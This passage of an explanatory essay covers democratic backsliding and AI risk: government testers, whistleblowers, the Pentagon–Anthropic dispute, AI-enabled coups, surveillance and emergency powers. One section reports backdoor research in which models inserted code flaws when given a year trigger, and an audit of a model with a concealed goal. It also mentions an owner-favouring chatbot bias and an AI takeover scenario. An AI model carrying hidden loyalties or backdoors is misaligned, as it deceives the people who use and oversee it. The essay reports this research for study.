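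Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A government overseeing AI has to learn about a dangerous model, judge the danger honestly and be able to stop the release. Backsliding could break this loop at any point. However, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not support the whole path. The cases below all concern early steps, and none ended in catastrophe.

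### Testers who can be overruled

Suppose a government tester finds that a new model gives working advice on making a dangerous virus and recommends delaying its release, but a minister wants the country to stay ahead of its rivals. If the minister can dismiss the tester or rewrite the agency's mission, the model may come out on schedule, and other testers will be more reluctant to recommend delays.

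In the United States, the Trump administration revoked one Biden-era AI safety measure and redirected another without needing a vote in Congress, because Congress had never written either into law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and his administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

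The episode mainly shows how little protection the testers had. It was more a change of policy than an attack on a check, and the renamed centre kept testing models. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute to emphasise security, calling it the AI Security Institute from February 2025, and that is not generally regarded as backsliding. No public case exists of an American official suppressing a test result that showed catastrophic danger.

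Since the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress probably cannot limit the president's power to dismiss members of an AI safety commission that enforces the law.

American oversight of advanced AI has relied on voluntary commitments. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies also signed an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

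Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards. A president cannot dismiss a private auditor, which gives auditors some protection that government testers lack. But the company that hires an auditor can usually replace it, and under a voluntary accord nobody can fine a company for ignoring the auditor's findings.

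Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. The board's ability to restrain a president who wanted a model released would depend on who appoints its members and who can remove them.

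Weak government testing leads to disaster only if other safeguards fail too. Companies have an incentive to find dangerous faults because a catastrophe would ruin them, and independent researchers often find faults after release. These safeguards don't help much with a model that a company uses only internally, or one whose first serious failure is irreversible.

### Employees who are afraid to speak

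The people building an AI model are the most likely to notice early that it is dangerous. If they expect to lose their jobs or savings for reporting a problem, they may keep quiet, and regulators will learn of it late or not at all.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them. In this case, a free press ended the threat, in a country where V-Dem still rated the checks on government as strong. Backsliding would make such threats harder to expose, especially if the government had a stake in the company's success.

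California responded to such concerns with a law that took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also give employees who assess or manage those risks an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and may not punish them for reporting a serious danger. Employees whose jobs don't involve safety get less protection. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

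Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and EU whistleblower protections began to cover breaches of the act.

These laws make it harder for one government to silence everyone. California's attorney general and judges do not answer to the president, and a company that sells its models in Europe has to satisfy the European Commission whatever the US government wants. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. European whistleblowers also depend on national courts for protection, so an employee in Orbán's Hungary would have had good reason to hesitate before reporting.

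### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also create danger by demanding that companies drop their limits on how customers use their models. A company that believes its model is too unreliable to control weapons may still give in if the government can ruin the company for refusing. The military then uses the model for work it cannot do safely, or officials use it for surveillance that no court has approved.

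In 2026 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, punished the AI company Anthropic for keeping two such limits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. The dates below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

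| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructs that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree; otherwise he will label it a supply chain risk, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
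| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 4 March | Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emails Amodei that "we are very close here" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
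| 27 August | The California court rules the government's actions illegal |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court upholds a separate designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The department mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the model's use during a military operation. Thayer (2026) defended the department's concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure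 whether a vital system will work.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer said the department could simply stop buying Claude if it was unhappy with it.

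In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had used a law that Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. Days before he declared the company a threat, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security, and months later agencies were still discussing how to use its new model, Mythos. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or alter a model once the department had installed it. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

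The Washington court considered a designation under a different law and came to the opposite conclusion. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation. The two courts' views of the technology are partly compatible, because a company that cannot change an installed model can still train the next one differently. Lin addressed that worry by saying that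 the department tests every new model before approving it.

The case is still open. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that the Pentagon kept its label on Anthropic after Lin's ruling in California. This did not defy the ruling, because the second designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

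Dropping a supplier over a contract term is an ordinary decision, and there is a democratic case for the department's position, since voters can't dismiss Amodei. Hegseth's order of 27 February came closer to backsliding because it tried to cut Anthropic off from customers whose work had nothing to do with the military. Lin found that no law allowed this. A government that can threaten a critic's whole business can discourage other companies from raising safety objections. Anthropic described this danger in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

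Despite the pressure, Anthropic has so far kept its two limits, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it. But the department could get around one company's refusal by going to its competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal had safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". If every supplier eventually accepts the government's terms, the remaining protections are the military's own interest in weapons that work and whatever limits Congress sets.

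Judge Lin's ruling came six months after Trump's order, which is quick for a major lawsuit but slow compared with the pace of AI development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving institutions too little time to deliberate. If so, even independent courts might correct a dangerous decision too late. The paper recommends ensuring beforehand that those with the most power over advanced AI are responsible, competent and accountable.

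### Promises that rivals cannot check

Backsliding in one country can also make AI more dangerous in others. Two governments may both prefer to slow AI development until they can control their most advanced models, but each may keep racing if it cannot tell whether the other has slowed down. This is harder to tell when a country's leader has intimidated its journalists and AI companies.

No governments have yet agreed to slow AI development. The best documented commitment is a narrower one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspections or penalties, so each country has to trust the other to keep it. It provides little evidence about the effects of backsliding, because military secrecy would make such a promise hard to check in any country.

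AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is being used to train a dangerous new model or to answer customers' questions. If inspectors could monitor advanced chips or visit data centres, outside checks might eventually make up for a closed political system, as they did in nuclear arms control. Rivals could then reach an agreement even if they trusted each other very little.

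Elections can also make promises less reliable. Biden's executive order on AI safety lasted 15 months before Trump revoked it, a normal result of a change of president. A promise written into law is more durable, unless the new leader controls the legislature.

Britain wants to start with broader principles. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The independent checks will matter most if the compact is to reassure rivals, because any government can endorse human control without changing what its laboratories do.

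### Binding rules in China, late rules in democracies

China introduced binding rules for generative AI before the European Union or the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessments focus heavily on political content. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, even though a loss of control might begin with one of these models.

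Chinese authorities have also begun to discuss that danger openly. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. An autocracy can evidently take the danger seriously, and its leaders have reason to, because an AI that nobody controls would threaten their power too.

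Outsiders can verify part of what China does. They can read the rules and public lists of registered services, and test the many Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre's mission includes promoting American AI, but other researchers can download the same models and repeat the tests.

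Outsiders cannot easily learn whether a Chinese regulator has ever stopped a model because of catastrophic risk, what the military is building, or what happens to an engineer who reports a dangerous fault. They also cannot tell how far the *Qiushi* essay reflects Xi's decisions. In Wuhan, local officials bypassed a reporting system that was excellent on paper. Some of the same questions are hard to answer about American laboratories, but a US court forced the Pentagon to submit its reasons for blacklisting Anthropic, and anyone can read the judge's account of them.

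Democracies have been slow to regulate AI even where checks are strong. Britain still has no dedicated AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not fine the developers of the most powerful models until August 2026. California's governor vetoed an AI bill in 2024 and signed a less strict one a year later. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the safety commitments that American companies made to Biden that year were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Congress passed no such regulation while he was in office.

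Democratic governments have also raced to develop AI. Both American parties have supported staying ahead of China, and companies compete for investors and customers under any system of government. Backsliding is therefore at most one of several causes of weak AI regulation. Its distinct effect may come later, if it prevents a country from discovering that its rules are inadequate or from replacing leaders who refuse to fix them.

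### What a real test would compare

The evidence that weak checks make AI more dangerous consists of cases and arguments. Nobody has measured the effect, and the cases are few, recent and mostly American.

A proper test would compare AI safety in countries whose checks weakened with those whose checks held, as Wigley and colleagues did for health care. Researchers would need to decide in advance what to measure, such as how often companies release models against testers' advice, how long dangerous faults stay hidden from regulators, or how often employees who report such faults lose their jobs.

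Too few countries build the most advanced AI for a comparison between them to show whether weaker checks change safety policy. Nearly all of the leading models come from the United States, where checks have weakened recently, and China, which had few to begin with. In the United States, the decline also coincided with a new governing party, stronger competition and much more capable models, any of which could have changed safety policy on its own.

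Dozens of countries regulate older technologies such as nuclear power, aviation and dangerous chemicals, and several of these countries have experienced backsliding. Researchers could also compare how inspectors and operators there behaved before and after politicians took control of the regulator. Official accident counts could be as misleading as official COVID-19 deaths, so researchers would need evidence that the government cannot alter. In April 1986, for example, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had admitted to an accident. Neighbouring countries might have no similar way to detect a dangerous AI model inside a closed laboratory.

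## How AI could help a regime remove its remaining checks and stay in power

AI can also be dangerous when it works as its owners intend. A government could use AI to replace or outwit the people who can still check its power, and then rule for far longer than past regimes have. So far no regime has made its rule permanent, and many declines in democracy have been short.

### How often countries recover

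Researchers at V-Dem call a decline in democracy that soon reverses a "U-turn". *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) counted 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023, or 52% of all episodes of autocratization. In the last 30 years the share was 73%. About 90% of U-turns restored or improved on the country's earlier level of democracy.

A U-turn counts only if a country's score falls and then rises by at least 0.10 each time, V-Dem's usual threshold, and the rise begins within five years of the end of the fall. A 2024 draft of the study calls the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, since most countries hold an election in that time. Argentina's score fell from 0.52 to 0.10 after a coup in 1966, then reached 0.57 by 1974, after elections had returned. That counts as a successful U-turn, although the army seized power again in 1976 and set up the most repressive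 dictatorship in the country's modern history.

The percentages leave out declines that are still under way. In the draft, which ran to 2022, 32 of the 46 episodes that had finished since the mid-1990s were U-turns, but another 40 had not finished. If none of those 40 reversed, the success rate would be 37% instead of 70%. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) also point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that 36 of the 68 U-turns that returned a country to roughly its old level of democracy began and ended under autocracy.

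Nord and Lindberg (2025) looked only at declines that began in democracies. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them, but 46% of all the declines reversed after a breakdown, on average within five years of starting.

Recent recoveries have rarely lasted. The 90% relapse rate that Scheppele cites matches the findings of Bianchi and colleagues, who studied countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Before 1994, about 82% of such recoveries lasted at least five years. Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) concluded that these findings and V-Dem's are more consistent than they seem, because V-Dem measured whether countries recover, while Bianchi and colleagues measured whether the recoveries last.

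In Sri Lanka, a democratic recovery failed before a later one succeeded. President Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the 2015 election to Maithripala Sirisena, who promised to limit the president's powers. Rajapaksa's loyalists still held posts throughout the state, and in 2018 Sirisena himself dismissed the prime minister and tried to give Rajapaksa the job. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency a year later. Mass protests forced him from office in 2022, and by 2025, according to Nord and colleagues, Sri Lanka had its highest democracy score ever.

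This record suggests that unstable countries struggle to sustain either democracy or autocracy. It is weaker evidence about a future in which rulers have much better tools, because these recoveries depended on elections, protests and officials who changed sides.

### What has ended totalitarian regimes

Totalitarian regimes leave much less room for opposition than other regimes, but some have still fallen. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare attributes these falls to foreign competition, internal resistance and the difficulty of succession, sometimes in combination.

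Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after 12 years and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia after less than four. In Romania, crowds turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, and the army changed sides within days. Succession is a slower check. A new leader may be unwilling or unable to rule like the old one. Nikita Khrushchev released many of Stalin's prisoners. Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reform the Soviet system and lost control of it, ending 74 years of communist rule.

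None of these forces is certain to work. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice. Also, too few totalitarian regimes have existed to estimate reliably how often they collapse.

Rulers' own mistakes can also lead to democracy. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800. In more than two-thirds of them, the evidence suggested that rulers had been trying to prevent democracy and had blundered. Good advice from an AI system might help a ruler avoid some of these errors, but only if the ruler accepts it. In 1941, for example, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade.

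### Why rulers have needed other people

Even the most powerful dictators have needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the state and workers to pay for it, and each group can refuse. In October 1989 the East German authorities assembled thousands of police and soldiers in Leipzig, but nobody ordered them to shoot at the roughly 70,000 demonstrators. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In 1980, strikes that began in the shipyards of Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union.

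The same protection works in democracies. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back from using force, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. Within hours, 190 legislators voted the decree down.

Automation could remove a regime's need for cooperation from soldiers, officials and workers. Autonomous weapons would fire on a crowd when ordered to, unless someone had designed them not to. AI systems could read intercepted messages, process arrests and draft decrees, so the regime would need fewer staff who might leak information or resign. If AI also produced most of a country's wealth, a general strike would do the government little harm.

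A ruler would need to automate only part of the armed forces. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of the way. But drones need maintenance, and data centres need electricity, spare parts and engineers, so for some years automation might mainly transfer the power to disobey from soldiers to technicians. There would be fewer technicians than soldiers, so a ruler could watch them more closely, but each would be harder to replace.

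### Routes to an AI-enabled power grab

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a person or small group, such as a head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power with very little human help, and identifies three main dangers.

One way is to make AI openly loyal to a leader. A president could insist that military and government AI systems obey all presidential orders, even illegal ones. This might look like ordinary efficiency or respect for the chain of command, and it could happen gradually as AI took over more jobs. Developers could instead train these systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, but someone would still have to stop the president from ordering a version without those limits.

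Someone inside a company or government might also train an AI system to behave normally while secretly serving that person's interests. Since AI increasingly helps build its successors, this hidden loyalty could pass into later models and spread to the institutions that use them.

No one is known to have done this, but researchers have tested parts of the idea. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and training data, and they found the goal. The fourth could only use the model from outside and failed. Independent auditors may therefore be able to detect hidden loyalties, but only if a company or government gives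 them the kind of access the three successful teams had.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access to the strongest systems. If an AI company could run millions of copies of a model that plans, persuades and finds security flaws better than any its rivals have, a few executives or officials could have the equivalent of a huge expert staff with no one who might object. Sharing the best systems with legislators, courts and auditors would reduce this advantage, but each extra user makes theft or misuse more likely.

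Rival companies and open models, which anyone can download and run, make a monopoly harder to keep. But open models help less if the leading group has far more computing power, or if AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. One of the main disagreements about this scenario is whether progress would accelerate that sharply.

A company may be able to control a government without seizing it by force. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours, describes an imaginary American company whose systems supply the government's security, data analysis and advice. In this scenario, AI companies pay most federal taxes by 2032. When the president considers blocking a merger, the government's economic models, which run on the company's technology, predict disaster, and the president drops the idea. The country still holds elections,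 though they no longer decide much.

Democratic governments promote their citizens' welfare partly because healthy, educated people pay more tax. A government that lived on revenue from AI would depend less on its citizens and so have less reason to promote their welfare. Oil offers a partial comparison, as many oil-rich states are autocracies that tax their people lightly. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time and reported in 2011 that they had found little evidence that oil made them more autocratic. Strong checks may protect a country if they are in place before the new wealth arrives.

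In a more extreme version, one country or company outgrows everyone else. A country that began with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would have 99% of it after about 25 years. Such growth would be very fast by historical standards, but rivals would still have a long time to copy the technology, restrict trade or threaten war. Hadshar considers this route speculative.

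Control of information could make every other route easier, because people cannot oppose a power grab they do not notice. If most people rely on AI for news and advice, a small bias in favour of the system's owner could affect millions of decisions, even if nobody planned it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI then changed the chatbot's instructions. Users caught the bias because Grok displayed its searches, and a subtler bias would be harder to find.

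Fear of losing control of the AI might discourage some people from using it this way. A comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with enormous power while few people remained to keep it in check, and that a system with its own goals could then take over. This argument would deter only leaders who believe it, and the most reckless leaders may be the least likely to believe it.

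### What surveillance technology already does

The best evidence on how current AI affects political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether facial recognition helps local authorities prevent unrest. They combined news records of 9,267 protests and other incidents from 2014 to 2020 with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts.

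Local authorities bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. Measuring whether the cameras worked was harder, because the places that buy cameras are often those that expect unrest. A simple comparison between places could therefore make effective cameras look useless.

Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using changes in the weather, which affect how many people protest but which the police cannot control. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in areas that had bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas that had bought little, which suggests that the technology discouraged people from taking part. The result held when the researchers allowed for differences in local wealth.

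The study does not fully separate the effect of facial recognition from that of other policing that may have come with it, and news records miss protests that censors hide. Surveillance did not prevent the 2022 protests against China's zero-COVID policy, though the police used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters afterwards. Surveillance seems to make protest rarer and riskier, but not impossible.

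The purchases also strengthened the industry. Companies that won facial recognition contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, for private customers as well as the state. An autocracy's purchases can therefore help to fund better technology, which in turn helps the regime.

In a second paper from 2023, the same economists studied exports of facial recognition. Chinese companies had made 201 deals to sell it abroad, compared with 128 for American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. American AI exports showed no such pattern. The purchases tended to coincide with declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions, but the data cannot show whether the technology caused the declines, since leaders who are already weakening courts and elections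 may also want more surveillance.

Citizens can use AI as well. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, journalists presented their reports through AI-generated newsreaders so the police could not identify and arrest them. Opposition volunteers had collected and published scanned tally sheets from most polling stations, which indicated that President Nicolás Maduro had lost, but he stayed in office. Better information helps people prove that a government has cheated, but someone with power still has to act on the proof.

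### Keeping a regime's goals after its leader dies

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered whether an AI capable of all human intellectual work could solve the problem of succession. Such an AI would not age, and its owners could copy it exactly. A ruler could give it detailed goals and put it in charge of the army, the police and the administration. If a copy started to behave differently after years of experience, the others could replace it with a fresh copy of the original.

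Digital storage makes this kind of preservation far more reliable than human memory or tradition. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of a file, each with an independent 1% chance per year of an error at a given point. Once a year it compares them and restores the version that most copies share. That version will be wrong only if at least two copies fail at that point, and the chance of this is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%. More copies and more frequent checks can reduce it almost without limit.

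It is easier to preserve an AI system's files than to keep the system doing what the ruler wanted. Judges can change what a constitution means without changing its words, and an AI would also have to apply old instructions to situations its maker never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the regime could consult copies of the original system, or even a detailed simulation of the ruler's brain, about hard cases. But if the system had misunderstood the ruler from the start, the regime would preserve that misunderstanding.

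Their argument is about what might become technically possible. It depends on people learning to give AI goals reliably, and on the regime having no serious outside enemies, because even a perfectly stable government can lose a war.

### How likely permanent rule is

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That is about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly over the first thousand years. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if only one country remains.

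Clare estimated the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. An early version of his profile gave an estimate of about 1 in 30,000, which still circulates. 80,000 Hours has since updated the profile in response to feedback, and the current estimate is about a hundred times higher.

| Step | Early version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it possible | 10% | 25% |
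| A regime is in a position to use it, or tries to | 3% | 25% |
| The regime succeeds in entrenching itself | 1% | 5% |
| Overall | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The steps differ slightly between the versions. In the early one, either a totalitarian state had to get the technology first or the first state to get it had to become totalitarian. In the current one, any leader or group has to try to use it. The current version also counts the permanent loss of one large country, a much less demanding outcome than Caplan's world government, so the two men's similar figures don't show that they agree.

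All the numbers in the chain are guesses, and the total depends heavily on the last one, the 5% chance that a regime that tried would succeed. Clare sets it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. If it were 20%, the total would rise to about 1.3%.

David Althaus, who studies the dangers of malevolent leaders and fanatical ideologies, objected to the early figure and doubted that other countries would resist so firmly. Autocracies have often helped one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War, and as Russia, Iran and North Korea do now. A group of them might control its own part of the world indefinitely without conquering the rest. Althaus thought there might be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a substantial share of humanity's future and cause immense suffering.

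Such partnerships tend to break down. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a pact with Stalin, and the 1950 alliance between China and the Soviet Union had collapsed by the early 1960s. But rivalry among autocracies protects people only if it weakens the regimes. China and the Soviet Union came close to war in 1969, and both governments survived.

### Why backsliding matters as a starting point

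An AI-enabled power grab could begin in a healthy democracy, for instance inside a company with a large technical lead. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship. The high breakdown rate that Nord and Lindberg found is consistent with this, because it also counts democracies that became electoral autocracies, where an opposition can still compete. Backsliding makes dictatorship easier to reach, since fewer people have to agree before a leader can take more power.

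Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to stay in office and needs the help of 20 people, including generals, judges, election officials and broadcasters. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing to help, and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 12%. If years of backsliding have already abolished the posts of 15 of them or taken away their powers, the president needs only the other five, and the chance that they all agree is 59%. If AI systems then take over the work of three of those five, the chance rises to 81%.

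Real people do not decide independently. One general's refusal may encourage others, as probably happened in Seoul, and fear can spread the same way. A backsliding leader also chooses loyal replacements, who are more likely to agree. The example still shows why AI is more dangerous in a state that has already lost most of its checks. Replacing three of 20 people with AI would have raised the chance of success only from 12% to 17%.

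Backsliding also affects who writes the rules for government AI. A legislature could require that military systems refuse illegal orders, that several independent bodies audit them for hidden loyalties, and that no single official can change their instructions. In the United States, the main policy on human judgement in using autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Courts and legislators who have lost their influence could do little about a change they opposed.

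Most backsliding governments do not build advanced AI and would have to buy it from American or Chinese companies, which could withdraw it or use it to gain influence over the buyer. Orbán's Hungary, for example, had no domestic AI industry that could have built systems to replace its police or soldiers. The United States has both weakening checks and most of the leading AI companies, so this danger depends far more on what happens to American institutions than on how many countries are backsliding.

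## How disasters and emergencies weaken democracy

Disasters can cause democratic backsliding, which may then make later disasters worse and lead to further backsliding. This two-way effect also makes it harder to tell how much harm backsliding does. If a country has weak checks on government power and a bad epidemic, the checks may have weakened during the epidemic.

### How an emergency shifts power

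About 90% of the world's constitutions have rules for emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* explains that these rules specify who can declare an emergency, when, and what powers follow. They are useful because a parliament may need weeks to debate a quarantine that should start immediately. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 173 states have ratified, also lets a government suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. The government must declare the emergency, notify the United Nations and do no more than the danger requires. It may never suspend certain other rights, such as freedom from torture.

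The powers that help a government handle an emergency are also useful to a leader who wants fewer checks. Ruling by decree bypasses the legislature, a ban on gatherings stops protests, and a law against spreading panic can be used to silence reporters. Governments can also delay elections, though most delays during COVID-19 were short. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* (Kneuer and Wurster, 2023) reports that countries postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 and held about twice as many on time. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

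Voters often want a strong response to an emergency. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from about 51% to 90% within two weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But fear does not always make people more authoritarian. The Loop's *Pandemic Europe three years on* describes an experiment in Central and Eastern Europe in which prompting people to think about their fears of COVID-19 did not make them more authoritarian, nationalist or hostile to outsiders.

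Emergency powers do the most damage to democracy when they outlast the danger. According to Think Global Health, many of the surveillance programmes the United States began after the 2001 attacks still existed in some form 20 years later. In May 2022, when Hungary's pandemic emergency was about to expire, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country. Orbán declared one the same day, which let him keep ruling by decree.

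### States of emergency and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version put the figure at 59% after controlling for economic development, inequality and other differences, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). These are relative increases. If a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in a normal year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

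The association between emergencies and democratic decline does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency. Turkey's president, Erdoğan, declared one after a failed coup in 2016, and his government then jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. But he had already been taking control of the judiciary for years. The coup attempt might also have led to mass arrests without a formal emergency. Even a lawful, temporary ban on protests lowers a country's democracy score, so some of the measured decline may be the emergency restrictions themselves.

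The kind of emergency seems to matter. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* links decline in consolidated democracies to emergencies declared over man-made events, but not to those declared over natural disasters. This may be because leaders looking for a pretext mostly choose political threats, which are easier to exaggerate than floods.

Generous emergency powers do not seem to save lives in natural disasters. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found, to their surprise, that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a natural disaster of a given severity. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possibility is that countries with a long history of deadly disasters wrote stronger powers into their constitutions.

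### Storms on island states

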